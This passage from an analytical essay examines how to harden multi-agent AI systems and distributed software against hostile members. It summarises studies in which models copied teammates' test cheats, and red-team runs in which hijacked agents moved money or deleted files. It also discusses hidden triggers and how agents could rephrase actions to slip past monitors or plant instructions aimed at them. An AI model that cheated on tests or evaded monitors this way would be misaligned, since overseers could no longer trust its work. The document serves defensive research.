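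He and Yu cite several studies suggesting that models' errors are substantially correlated. Turkmen and colleagues found that majority votes among language models improve results less than they would if errors were independent, and that the gains level off. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models about what is true can do no better than asking once, and can amplify shared misconceptions. A study of computer code found that mixing models made results more robust, although errors still clustered. He and Yu give no figure for how often different model families approve the same bad request, but they describe how to estimate it from test cases with known answers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) advises assuming that correlation may be high among validators that share a model family, prompt or document collection, unless measurements justify a lower value.

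Even measured pairwise correlations can mislead. Suppose three validators each approve two bad requests out of 100, and each pair has one of these errors in common. There are two ways this can happen:

| Pattern of errors | Bad requests passed if two votes are enough | Bad requests passed if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One request fools all three, and each validator also errs once alone | 1 | 1 |
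| Three requests each fool a different pair | 3 | 0 |

The pairwise figures are identical, but a unanimous vote is safe only in the second pattern. A designer therefore has to measure how often a whole quorum errs together.

Vaid's results show how shared information can lead models that otherwise behave differently to cheat at the same time. Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra each work on the same problem and decide independently after reading the team record. At the rates in Vaid's experiment, all three would cheat 0.7 percent of the time if the record contained no accepted cheat, and 48 percent of the time if it contained one. These models all come from OpenAI, but two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

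Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. One such agent in a team of four would at least have raised an alarm. But because Luna copied the cheat nearly every time, about two thirds of the agents would have to be models that resist it to keep cheaters below a third of the group.

It is also hard to predict which models will resist. Vaid cites a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In the mind virus experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to messages that asked agents to perform an action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as susceptible as GPT-5.4. Two models from one developer can differ more than models from two developers, so brand names are a poor measure of diversity.

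Using different models helps with monitoring as well as voting. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another family. The Hugging Face investigation shows why. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out, and they found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

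A measured error rate also goes out of date. He and Yu suggest repeating the measurements about every 30 days, and immediately after any validator's weights change. They also warn that an error rate averaged over ordinary requests does not hold when an attacker chooses the requests. If two model families make the same mistake on one request in 10,000, ordinary use will rarely trigger it, but an attacker who finds that request can submit it every time.

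## How AI agent systems change when one member is assumed hostile

A travel-booking system might have one AI agent that plans the trip, another that sends emails and a third that buys tickets. If the third agent is hostile, it can spend the user's money whatever the planner decides. In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) measured how much damage one such agent can do, then had a language model redesign the team to limit it.

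### A designer and an attacker take turns

The main tests covered planning trips, acting as a personal assistant, writing financial articles and writing code. Each team of agents started with two common safeguards that restrict which tools its agents can use. An attacker model then picked one agent and replaced its instructions. The attacker had 25 attempts and could learn from earlier ones. Some of the altered agents transferred large sums of money, planned trips into areas struck by natural disasters or deleted all the files on the user's device. Another added a promise of a 600 percent return on a stock to a financial article.

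A second model, the designer, then revised the team over 25 rounds. In each round it started from an earlier version, usually one with a high score, studied the five most damaging attacks on it, and changed the design. The attacker then got another 25 attempts. The method selected as the final version the one with the highest sum of two scores, for the quality of its work with no hostile agent and for its safety under the worst attacks found. The safety score estimates the worst-case loss for f = 1, because the attacker sees the finished design before choosing which agent to take over.

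A judge model rated safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. The table gives the average for the five worst runs in each case:

| Job | Original team, no hostile agent | Original team, one hostile agent | Redesigned team, one hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

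The redesign removed almost all of the loss for articles and code, and about two thirds of it for travel planning. When no agent was hostile, the redesign left the quality of travel planning about the same and raised the quality of the other three jobs.

In a harder test, the attacker had to make a particular agent carry out a particular harmful action. Against the two original safeguards, it succeeded 56 percent of the time in travel planning and 47 percent in code. Its success rates were only slightly lower, at 52 and 45 percent, against guardian agents, which watch all messages and tool calls and stop the run if they notice something malicious. Against the redesigned teams, the rates were 17 and 25 percent. An extra safety agent is therefore not enough by itself, and its position in the team matters.

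P2, the claim that loss jumps, fits the original teams well. But four hostile agents could be a majority in these small teams, so even one was not a small share. The scores therefore can't show what happens as the hostile share, ε, approaches zero.

### A new structure, reached in small steps

In one of the original teams, a central planner could send any instruction directly to the agents that had tools. The designer added a safety agent to filter the planner's instructions, and the attacker had to fall back on weaker attacks. In many of the final designs, an action needed at least three agents: one to give the instruction, one to propose the action, for example by drafting an email, and one to approve it. Agents also watched one another for mistakes. If the team had sent spam, for instance, other agents would notice and send an apology.

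In the first section, a rule like this, under which other sensors must confirm a reading before it counts, was a candidate for a real change of form. The teams did end up with a different structure, since a single agent could no longer act on its own authority. Yet the designer got there by making one ordinary edit per round, as instructed, such as rewriting an agent's role, adding or removing an agent, changing the rule for who speaks next or adding a few tools. Most of these edits only change a setting or add a part. So P3, the claim of a difference in kind, may be true of the finished teams, but the argument for starting over still fails here, because the designer reached the new design by small edits to the old one.

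Nöther and colleagues also ran the method without giving the designer a team to start from. It still found strong designs, but the search was slower and less stable, and the results were slightly worse. The designer still made one change at a time after its first version, so the experiment doesn't compare stepwise editing with a complete redesign.

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *AutoRAS*. Their method represents a team as a sequence of symbols for agents, connections and checks, and learns from failures when the team runs. On four sets of tasks, attacks cut the average accuracy of its teams from 74.3 to 72.1 percent. Teams designed by AFlow, which MaMa builds on, fell from 71.5 to 57.3 percent because AFlow optimizes only for performance. The AutoRAS teams often required corroboration before a risky tool call, a rule similar to those MaMa found with a quite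 different search method.

Yue and colleagues argue that "patch-style" defences alone cannot reliably protect such teams, which need a redesign that puts safety first. Their evidence is an experiment in which withholding reports of safety problems from the design method raised the loss under attack from 0.7 to 6.5 points on one set of exam questions. This is a good reason to give a designer feedback about failures, as MaMa also does, but the experiment did not compare a patched team with a redesigned one.

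When Nöther and colleagues repeated the design process with an attacker that could take over two or three agents at once, average quality across the four jobs fell from 3.7 to 3.3 and then to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The personal assistant did worst, falling from 3.4 to 1.5. A limit of 50 messages and tool calls per run may be part of the reason, since every extra check counts toward it. Only the travel team's safety score rose steadily, and the code team's fell from 4.6 to 4.0, although the paper describes the resulting teams as safer. Most of the teams designed for one hostile agent stayed safe with up to three anyway, so planning for one looks like the better choice here.

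All these safety scores reflect the strongest attacks that one model found in 25 attempts, and a better attacker might do more damage. In a trial on travel planning, GPT-5-mini did far less damage than two open models with around 30 billion parameters, possibly because it was less willing to attack. Nöther and colleagues chose an open model as the attacker because of such refusals. An agent with overwritten instructions is also a weak stand-in for a capable misaligned one, which could understand the whole system better and pursue a plan across many tasks.

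The agents in the main tests were all copies of Llama 3.3, so whatever turned one hostile might well affect the others. AI control means designing a deployment to stay safe even if the model works against its operators. This approach treats any instance as potentially hostile, so it cannot rely on only a few being misaligned.

### Who can influence whom

The structure of a team also matters when the agents only answer questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, gave teams of five agents multiple-choice exam questions and told some of the agents to mislead the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

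| How the team works | No hostile agents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes its work to the next | 84.3 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
| Random connections | 85.6 | 81.7 | 35.3 | 18.3 |
| Debate | 85.0 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 30.7 |
| Central controller, with ordinary agents hostile | 84.3 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 32.0 |
| Central controller, with the controller hostile | 84.3 | 13.7 | | |
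| Reputation scores | 88.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |

One hostile controller did more damage than three hostile ordinary agents. The team with the hostile controller scored 13.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the controller was steering the team towards wrong answers. A designer therefore can't predict the loss from the number of hostile agents alone, even when that number, f, is 1.

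The best structure also depends on f, the number of hostile agents. With one hostile agent, random connections did better than the chain or debate, but with two they did worse than either. An engineer who tested with only one might therefore choose the structure that performs worst of the three with two.

The last row is the system Li and colleagues designed, which has no central controller. Each agent keeps two counts for every other agent, one of bad messages and one of good ones, both starting at 1. After three bad messages and no good ones, the counts are 4 and 1, which gives an estimated misbehaviour rate of 80 percent. In the full version, older messages gradually count for less. Agents also share their estimates, but each ignores a report that differs sharply from its own experience unless it already trusts the source. Messages then go mainly to agents with good reputations.

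With three of the five agents hostile, this team still answered 83.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for the same system without reputation scores. This is consistent with the limits on hostile majorities from earlier sections, which apply when honest components can rely only on what the others report. Here, each agent checks the others' answers with a language model that can answer most of the questions itself. The reputation scores let the honest agents ignore the hostile ones, but with three hostile agents the team did no better than a single agent reasoning step by step, which also scored 83.0 percent. The protection would presumably be weaker on tasks too hard for the checkers.

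In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three agents learned when to communicate. In each round, an agent chose one of six actions, such as working alone, sending its answer to everyone or debating with one other agent. The training rewarded correct answers and short exchanges, and its objective did not account for hostile members. When the researchers replaced one agent with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 92.9 to 90.0 percent. By comparison, a debate system lost 8.6 points, and two other systems lost 10.

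If this result holds up, it is a counterexample to P2, because the team that did best in good conditions also lost the least. But the test had only 70 questions, so the drops amount to two, six and seven questions. Those numbers are too small to rank the systems confidently.

Quizzes probably make hostile agents look less dangerous than they are. An ordinary member of a quiz team has to persuade the others, but an agent that can buy tickets can act alone. An agent told to mislead its teammates on every question is also much easier to notice than a capable hostile agent that does most of its work well.

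### Choosing the answer closest to the others

In deVadoss and Artzt's proposal, described in the first section, a system acts only on an output that enough models agree on. This works for a yes-or-no decision, but two honest models rarely write the same paragraph, so longer answers need some other way to recognise agreement.

Some rules inspired by Byzantine fault tolerance score each agent's answer separately. CP-WBFT picks the answer with the highest confidence score, and in one version the agents state their own confidence. DecentLLMs has several evaluator models score every answer and combines their scores with a multidimensional version of the median. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, argue that such rules miss useful evidence because they do not compare the answers with one another.

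Their own rule adapts Krum, described in the section on training, from gradients to text. A manager gives the same piece of work to m agents, of which at most f are hostile. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, and the manager uses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and f = 2, an answer must be close to six others to score high. Two hostile agents can submit nearly identical answers, but each answer must still be close to five honest ones.

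Wang and colleagues tested the new rule on 500 tasks in education, finance, health care, law and news, with two hostile agents in a group of ten. The attacker kept revising the hostile answers to suit whichever rule the manager used. The attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time against existing rules and almost never against the new one. The agents ran on a random mix of six models, and attacks became less successful as the mix grew more varied.

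The defence broke down when the manager assumed one hostile agent and there were two. Assuming too many barely affected the answers when no agent was hostile, so Wang and colleagues recommend setting f, the assumed number of hostile agents, to m/2 − 1, where m is the total number of agents. For ten agents, f is four. In MaMa, by contrast, assuming more hostile agents made the work worse. Krum wastes honest contributions, which is a drawback in training but matters less when a single good answer is enough, although someone still has to pay for all ten agents.

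The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test results. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − δ to the correct one (where 1 is a perfect match), the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²δ, with

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents, C² is about 10 when f = 2 and 25 when f = 4. To guarantee a similarity of just 0.5, the honest answers would have to score above 0.95 when f = 2 and above 0.98 when f = 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might work when honest answers vary a lot in quality.

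The rule is an addition by the first section's test, since it replaces only the step in which the manager combines the answers. It needs an honest manager, and the hostile controller above shows how much depends on that, but a small ordinary program could compare the answers, which would leave fewer decisions to a model. A bigger weakness is that similar answers are not always equally safe, since a long program with one planted flaw can be very similar to a sound one.

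### Answering only when enough models could have said the same

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses flaws that nobody could find by inspecting an output, such as a credit card number hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. But the model that hid the number assigns that exact picture a much higher probability than honest models do, and many generative models can calculate such probabilities.

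Consensus sampling uses k models, and the designer assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which. The system makes up to R attempts, each of which goes like this:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would produce that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio, and otherwise discard it.

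If all R attempts fail, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose two honest models and a hostile one respond to the same request, so k = 3 and s = 2. Outputs A and B are fine, and X is unsafe:

| | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Honest model 2 | 39.9% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Hostile model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two smallest | 19.95% | 19.95% | 0.1% |

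A system that picked a model at random would return X about a third of the time. Consensus sampling draws X just as often but accepts only 0.3 percent of those draws, because both honest models assign X a very low probability. The bottom row gives the chances of returning each output in a single attempt, which add up to 40 percent. With up to five attempts, the system abstains 7.8 percent of the time and returns X 0.23 percent of the time.

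Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R, the number of attempts allowed, times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, five attempts give a bound of 5 × 0.1 percent, or 0.5 percent. Ten attempts would cut abstentions to 0.6 percent but double the bound to 1 percent. The guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", so no one has to specify one.

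If the designer sets s equal to k, the two averages in step 3 are the same and the system always returns its first output, as if it had picked a model at random. For a system that already draws on several models, choosing s works much like choosing how many readings to drop in a trimmed mean, and guarding against one hostile model only means lowering s by one. That counts against P3. However, the system then has a smaller goal, which is to return a fairly safe answer or none.

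The system may often give no answer. If honest model 1 always produced A and honest model 2 always produced B, they would have no output in common and the system would never answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, because even harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin after R failed attempts, and either abstains or returns one of the outputs it had discarded. This variant answers more often, but it sometimes returns outputs that the original rule would have withheld.

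The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, where R is the number of attempts. For five attempts, that is about 2.6 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so the bound does not rule out leaking one over 21 responses.

Consensus sampling works better against hidden triggers than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. To succeed with a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models, which is difficult if different developers trained them separately. But the same jailbreak often works on many models, and if it makes all of them likely to produce the same unsafe output, consensus sampling will return that output.

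## When protection can be added to an existing system

Even if P3, the claim of a difference in kind, is true, the argument for starting over also depends on the claim that adding measures one at a time can't reach the best design. This doesn't follow from P3, because small changes can add up to a large one. But it is true in some cases, the simplest of which involves only two measures.

### Two ways to steal the same money

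Suppose a company uses an AI agent for its bookkeeping. A hostile agent could pay an accomplice directly, or change a supplier's bank details so that the next ordinary payment goes to the accomplice. Either method could cost the company $100,000, but the agent can use only one, because the company will notice the first theft and switch the agent off. Having a person confirm large payments would cut the possible loss from direct payments to $10,000. Phoning suppliers before changing their bank details would do the same for redirected payments.

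| Guards in place | Worst-case loss | Average loss if the agent picks a route at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One | $100,000 | $55,000 |
| Both | $10,000 | $10,000 |

An engineer who adds guards one at a time, and keeps each only if it lowers the worst-case loss, will reject both, because a hostile agent can use the route that is still unguarded. So the engineer will never reach the design with both guards, which cuts that loss by 90 percent.

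But both guards are additions by the first section's test, and the company can install them in either order without changing anything else. The only problem is the rule for accepting a step. With 20 routes, the worst case would stay at $100,000 until the last guard was in place, and trying every combination of guards would take about a million tests. Counting the open routes would show progress at every step, provided the engineer knows all of them. MaMa's stepwise search was partly protected against this problem because a round could start from an earlier version other than the best one.

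If the agent doesn't know which route is open and picks at random, it runs into the first guard half the time, so the average loss falls by $45,000. If the agent knows the open route with probability p and otherwise guesses, the guard saves $45,000 × (1 − p) per attempted theft. A guard that costs $5,000 per attempt is therefore worth having if p is below about 89 percent. The agent probably won't stay uninformed for long, because it learns which route is guarded when its payment request goes to a person for approval.

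The plant with 10,000 separate tank controllers is a harder case. No combination of repairs inside the controllers leads to the best design, so a better rule for accepting steps would not help.

### The theorem of the second best

An economic theorem published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956 seems to support starting over. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) quotes it and sets out the mathematics. The theorem concerns an economy in general equilibrium, where all markets balance at once, and the "Paretian conditions", which hold when nobody can gain without someone else losing. If a new constraint "prevents the attainment of one of the Paretian conditions", the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

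For example, suppose a monopoly sells coffee for $1 a cup more than it costs to make, and nobody can stop it. Suppose also that for every cup of tea that a higher price discourages, people buy half a cup more coffee. An extra cup of coffee is worth $1 more to its buyer than it costs to make, so the half cup is a gain of 50 cents. Each cup of tea not sold loses only tea's own markup. Raising the price of tea therefore helps until tea sells for 50 cents above cost. If coffee sold at cost, it would be best to sell tea at cost too.

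In the general model, someone chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ to make a value F as large as possible, subject to a limit G = 0. Write Fᵢ for the gain in F from slightly more of xᵢ, and Gᵢ for how much of the limit it uses up. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i.

Lipsey and Lancaster then suppose that one of these conditions cannot hold, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. At the best point under this extra constraint, the right-hand side of each other condition is multiplied by a factor that usually isn't 1.

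Lipsey and Lancaster noted that this applies to all maximisation problems, not just economic ones. But Wiens points out that the constraint has to block one of the ratios above, a condition that informal versions leave out. A cap on a single quantity doesn't block a ratio. In Wiens's model of a society that balances freedom, equality and security, capping equality at 0.6 when the ideal is about 0.76 doesn't change the rule for balancing freedom against security.

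The old conditions also hold if F and G are separable, which roughly means that the quantities do not affect one another's value or cost. If nobody switched between tea and coffee, tea should still sell at cost. *Separability and public finance*, by Laroque and Gauthier, sets out assumptions under which the best policy still follows the old rules. Wiens considers separability unusual in an economy with thousands of products. Engineers have an advantage over economists because they can build a system from parts that affect one another as little as possible.

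The theorem is a good reason for anyone hardening a system to recheck every choice that was right when all components were honest. For example, the fastest way to authenticate a message may no longer be the best. But the theorem compares only the best points before and after the new constraint, so it doesn't show whether a series of small changes can lead from one to the other. It also doesn't cover the two-route example, because it assumes quantities that vary continuously, while each guard is either present or absent. Lipsey himself, in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), criticised general rules for piecemeal improvement but still recommended piecemeal improvements in specific contexts.

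### Systems tuned for days when nothing goes wrong

The strongest engineering case for redesign comes from PBFT, the protocol that keeps a bank's replicas consistent even if some of them lie, and from its successors. Their designers competed to make them fast when every machine was honest. Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, tested what happened when one was not. They compared PBFT and a faster successor, Zyzzyva, with their own system, Aardvark. The table shows requests handled per second, with four replicas:

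| Situation | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing faulty | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| One client sends inconsistent authentication codes (for Aardvark, invalid ones) | 0 | 0 | 38,667 |
| The leader sends its messages 10 milliseconds late | 4,853 | 5,029 | 37,340 |
| One client floods the network | Crash | Crash | 7,873 |
| One replica floods the network | 251 | 0 | 11,706 |

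The attack in the second row exploits a shortcut that PBFT and Zyzzyva use to save time. Instead of signing its request, a client attaches a separate short code for each replica, computed with a key that only the client and that replica share. A faulty client can send a correct code for the leader and wrong ones for everyone else. The leader accepts the request and passes it on, but the other replicas can't verify it or tell whether the client or the leader is to blame. PBFT responds by replacing the leader, and the client can then repeat the attack.

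The zero-throughput results partly reflect unfinished software. Zyzzyva's procedure for resolving such conflicts was incomplete, and PBFT replaced leaders so often that the experiment never finished. As specified, both protocols would have kept running slowly. The crashes under flooding were also faults of the prototypes. The late-leader result is better evidence about design, because both specifications let a slow leader stay in place if it is not slow enough to trigger a replacement.

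Aardvark differs from PBFT in three main ways, and each looks wasteful when nothing is faulty.

Clients sign their requests. Anyone can check a signature, so all honest replicas agree on whether a request is valid, and the attack in the second row fails. But signatures take much more computing than the short codes. Adding them to PBFT cut its speed from 61,710 requests per second to 31,777.

In Aardvark, each pair of replicas has its own network card and cable, and each replica keeps messages from clients and from every other replica in separate queues. A machine that floods one connection therefore can't block the rest. Clement, Wong and colleagues mention a single broken network card that shut down the immigration system at Los Angeles airport. When nothing is faulty, the extra cables bring no benefit, and they rule out a faster method in which the network hardware copies one message to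 all replicas at once. The separate queues also made it easy to use each machine's second processor, which is the main reason Aardvark is about 22 percent faster than PBFT with signatures.

Aardvark also changes its leader regularly, even if the leader has done nothing wrong. A new leader has to reach 90 percent of the best recent speed after five seconds, and the requirement then rises until the leader misses it. A hostile leader must therefore keep up with an honest one or lose its position. The system handles no new requests during a change, but a change takes about as much work as agreeing on one request. Switching the feature off raised the speed only from 38,667 to 39,771.

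Aardvark's top speed is about 37 percent lower than PBFT's. The difference matters less when requests involve more work for the replicas. If each request takes 100 microseconds to carry out, even doubling PBFT's agreement overhead would slow the whole service by only about 12 percent.

These results support P2, since the systems that were fastest with honest machines did worst with one faulty machine. They also fit the logic of the second best, because faults made several previously right choices wrong. Aardvark keeps PBFT's basic structure, including its agreement messages and its procedure for replacing a leader, although Clement, Wong and colleagues call for a new approach to building such systems. They also measured versions between PBFT and Aardvark. Signatures, separate queues and regular leader changes are all additions by the first section's test.

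Engineers had to change how they judged each step. If they measure speed only with honest machines, they will reject signatures, because signatures halve it. If they measure only the worst case, they may still reject signatures, because signing requests does not stop a flood of them from crashing the system.

### Adding protection to two widely used systems

The same group wrote a software library to make protection easy to add, described in *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009). The library gives an existing service a sequence of requests that all honest replicas agree on. The group tested it on ZooKeeper and the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), two open-source systems that data centres already used. ZooKeeper helps other programs coordinate, for example by choosing a leader, and tolerates servers that crash but not servers that send false information.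 HDFS spreads large files over many machines but keeps its directory on a single machine, so the whole system can halt if that machine crashes.

UpRight lets the operator choose two numbers. The system stays up despite u faulty machines, and it stays right as long as at most r of them send something false. The others may only fail to send messages. This takes

2u + r + 1

machines. The formula follows from the same overlap argument as PBFT's: two quorums of n − u machines share at least n − 2u, which must be at least r + 1 so that one shared machine is truthful.

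If no machine lies, r is 0 and the formula gives 2u + 1 machines, the number needed for crash faults. If every faulty machine may lie, r equals u and the formula gives 3u + 1, the number needed for Byzantine faults. To survive two faults, an operator needs five machines if neither faulty machine lies, six if one may and seven if both may. Only u + r + 1 machines have to run the service itself, which is four of the six when one may lie.

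Converting ZooKeeper took 604 new or changed lines in its 13,589-line server, plus 554 lines for an alternative way of taking snapshots. Much of this work was to make all replicas behave identically. If each replica read its own clock or drew its own random numbers, two honest replicas would give different answers, so the program had to use a time and a random seed that the library supplied with each request.

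The protected versions were slower, but usually not by much:

| Task | Original | With UpRight | Share of original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper, 90 percent reads and 10 percent writes (operations per second) | 15,645 | 10,823 | 69% |
| HDFS, reading (megabytes per second) | 746 | 717 | 96% |
| HDFS, writing (megabytes per second) | 238 | 167 | 70% |

HDFS needed up to 2.5 times as much processor time for writes and up to twice as much for reads. ZooKeeper also needed significantly more per request.

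In the original HDFS, a faulty storage machine could return the wrong block of data along with that block's own valid checksum, and the client would accept it. Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues first planned to turn each storage machine into a group of replicas that could tolerate false answers from some members, but they dropped the plan because it would have disrupted the system's rules about where to keep copies. Instead, they had the directory store a cryptographic fingerprint of each block. A client compares the data it receives with the fingerprint and tries another machine if they don't match. This fix took about 950 lines of code across the client, the storage machines and the directory, while the changes that let replicas share the directory took just under 1,750.

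UpRight is strong evidence that an existing program can gain protection against components that lie without being rewritten. But converting ZooKeeper left 5,644 lines of its own replication code unused, so the conversion replaced one layer rather than extending it. The library has more than 20,000 lines and borrows Aardvark's methods for staying fast under attack. Specialists had to rethink the agreement layer once, and each service could then adopt it with relatively small changes. The library also relies on faults being mostly independent. Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues say there may be no feasible way to survive a shared software bug that lets an intruder control all the replicas, a difficulty that copies of one AI model also raise.

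### Five years to separate web sites

Google's Chrome browser was an existing system with no suitable place to add a guard. A browser runs code from every site a person visits, including hostile ones. Chrome ran this code in low-privilege processes (separately running programs with their own memory), meant to keep an attacker from taking over the computer. But one process could hold pages from several sites, so an attacker who took over that process could read a victim's bank page if it was in the same memory.

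Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe how Google changed Chrome. They assume that any process that displays web pages may be compromised. Each of these processes is therefore limited to pages from one site, and a more privileged part of the browser blocks its access to other sites' passwords, cookies and stored data.

The project took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. The hardest part was handling frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages, such as an advertisement in a news article. Chrome had been written on the assumption that all the frames on a page were in the same process. When frames were split between processes, almost every feature that worked on a whole page had to be changed. To find a word on a page, for example, the browser now has to search in several processes and combine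 the results, without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame. Printing, screen readers and the back button needed similar changes.

Chrome also had to stop a hostile page from requesting another site's private data as if it were a picture or a script. Many sites label their files with the wrong type, so blocking by file type alone would have stopped 20 percent of responses. The engineers added a check of each file's first few characters, which brought the figure below 1 percent but lets some sensitive files through.

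Users noticed little of this. Total memory use rose by 9 to 13 percent. At the points Google reported, the time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25 percent on average across all kinds of navigation, though returning to an earlier page took up to 28 percent longer. In the six months after the launch, Google received two reports of bugs that let one site read another's data, compared with nine in the six months before, and site isolation protected against both bugs.

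Smaller patches had not been enough. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a way to read memory by exploiting how processors guess upcoming instructions. Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, to make the processor harder to time, and changed how they ran scripts, which slowed some programs by up to 15 percent. Reis and colleagues concluded that attackers could get around the clock changes and that the script changes could not cover every variant. Once Chrome put sites in separate processes, it was able to remove the script changes and restore its precise clocks. Mozilla reached a similar conclusion. According to The Hacker News (2021), Mozilla began separating sites in Firefox in April 2018 and was still rolling out the change three years later.

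Site isolation is a change of form by any reasonable standard, and P3's defenders can fairly cite it as support. Yet Google made the change in stages, while people kept using the browser. It first separated browser extensions from web pages, which affected about 1 percent of page loads, and then let companies choose particular sites to isolate. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the later stages: Chrome 67 began isolating all sites on desktop computers, and Chrome 77 began isolating sites on Android, but only those that users log into. So even a change that reaches nearly every part of a system can be made to an existing one, although calling it an "addition" would stretch the word.

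Engineers also kept working on the isolation after launch. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* lists features in which they fixed ways around it, including payment handling and WebSockets (a way for pages to exchange messages with servers).

### Conditions for adding protection

The successful additions in this and earlier sections share four features:

1. There is a clear boundary that every harmful action has to cross. ZooKeeper already received its work as messages from clients, so UpRight could stand in between. Chrome had no such boundary between frames, and building one took most of the five years.
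2. Someone can check what crosses the boundary. An HDFS client can compare a block with its fingerprint, and participants in the 1987 compiler prove that they have followed the protocol.
3. The harm that can still get through is limited. A hostile web page can still misuse its own site's data, but no longer has access to every site in the same process.
4. The check doesn't give an attacker a new way in. Some checks in secure computation leaked the secrets they were supposed to protect. Aardvark's signatures could have caused a different problem, because a client could keep replicas busy by sending many bad ones. Replicas therefore test a cheap code first, and they ignore a client for ten minutes if its code is valid but its signature isn't.

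An addition can be worthwhile even when one of these conditions holds only partly. Site isolation, for example, doesn't protect images, but it removed a large class of attacks. The conditions are most useful for finding where a proposed measure is likely to fail.

### Monitors, approvals and permissions for AI agents

Operators who want to harden a deployed AI agent usually have three options that don't require retraining it. They can give it fewer permissions, require approval for some actions, or have another model monitor what it does. A bookkeeping agent is a convenient test of these options because it handles money, reads messages from strangers, and does work that a company can't easily stop.

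The boundary is clear if the agent can reach the bank only through an ordinary program that checks every payment. It is much less clear if the agent can also run commands on a computer or browse the web, since either ability opens more routes than anyone can list. Agents that share a workspace have further routes, as when OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through folder names in a software store. Chrome's history suggests that even a careful team will keep finding routes it missed. An approval step has the same weakness, because it covers only the actions that someone thought to include.

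Some of the agent's work is easy to check, and the rest is hard. An ordinary program can compare a payment with an order and a delivery record. A forecast or a new piece of software has no existing record to compare it with, so a person or another model has to judge it. If the agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review properly, a person would need ten hours to review them all and will probably start skimming. A monitoring model can keep up, but it may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both are copies of the same model.

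Some kinds of harm are easier to limit than others. If the agent can make at most 20 payments a day of up to $500 each, it can steal no more than $10,000 a day that way. Without the daily limit, the cap on each payment would achieve little, because the agent could make as many small payments as it liked. Backups similarly limit the damage from deleted files. Secrets have no comparable cap, because the company can't take back a customer list once it has leaked, and the agent could send it out in small pieces.

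Among added protections, monitors raise the most concern about new routes of attack. A monitor has to read text that a hostile agent may have written, which can include instructions aimed at the monitor. If the monitor can also run commands or change files, controlling it may be more useful to an attacker than controlling the original agent. An agent can also learn from the monitor's verdicts. If a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and the agent can rephrase a rejected action and try again, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 88 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

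Stopping the agent at the first alarm keeps that chance at 10 percent, but it also means that any false alarm stops the work. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest actions and the agent takes 100 actions a day, this will happen on about 63 percent of days. An outsider could also stop the work on purpose by sending the agent an email that sets off the monitor. A company might reasonably accept these stoppages for large payments and let the agent retry when it is only sorting receipts.

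Narrower permissions avoid most of these problems. A program that allows payments only to a fixed list of accounts doesn't evaluate the agent's reasons, so a persuasive explanation can't get any other payment approved. However, this protection fails if the agent can still edit suppliers' bank details, because it can then add an accomplice's account to the list.
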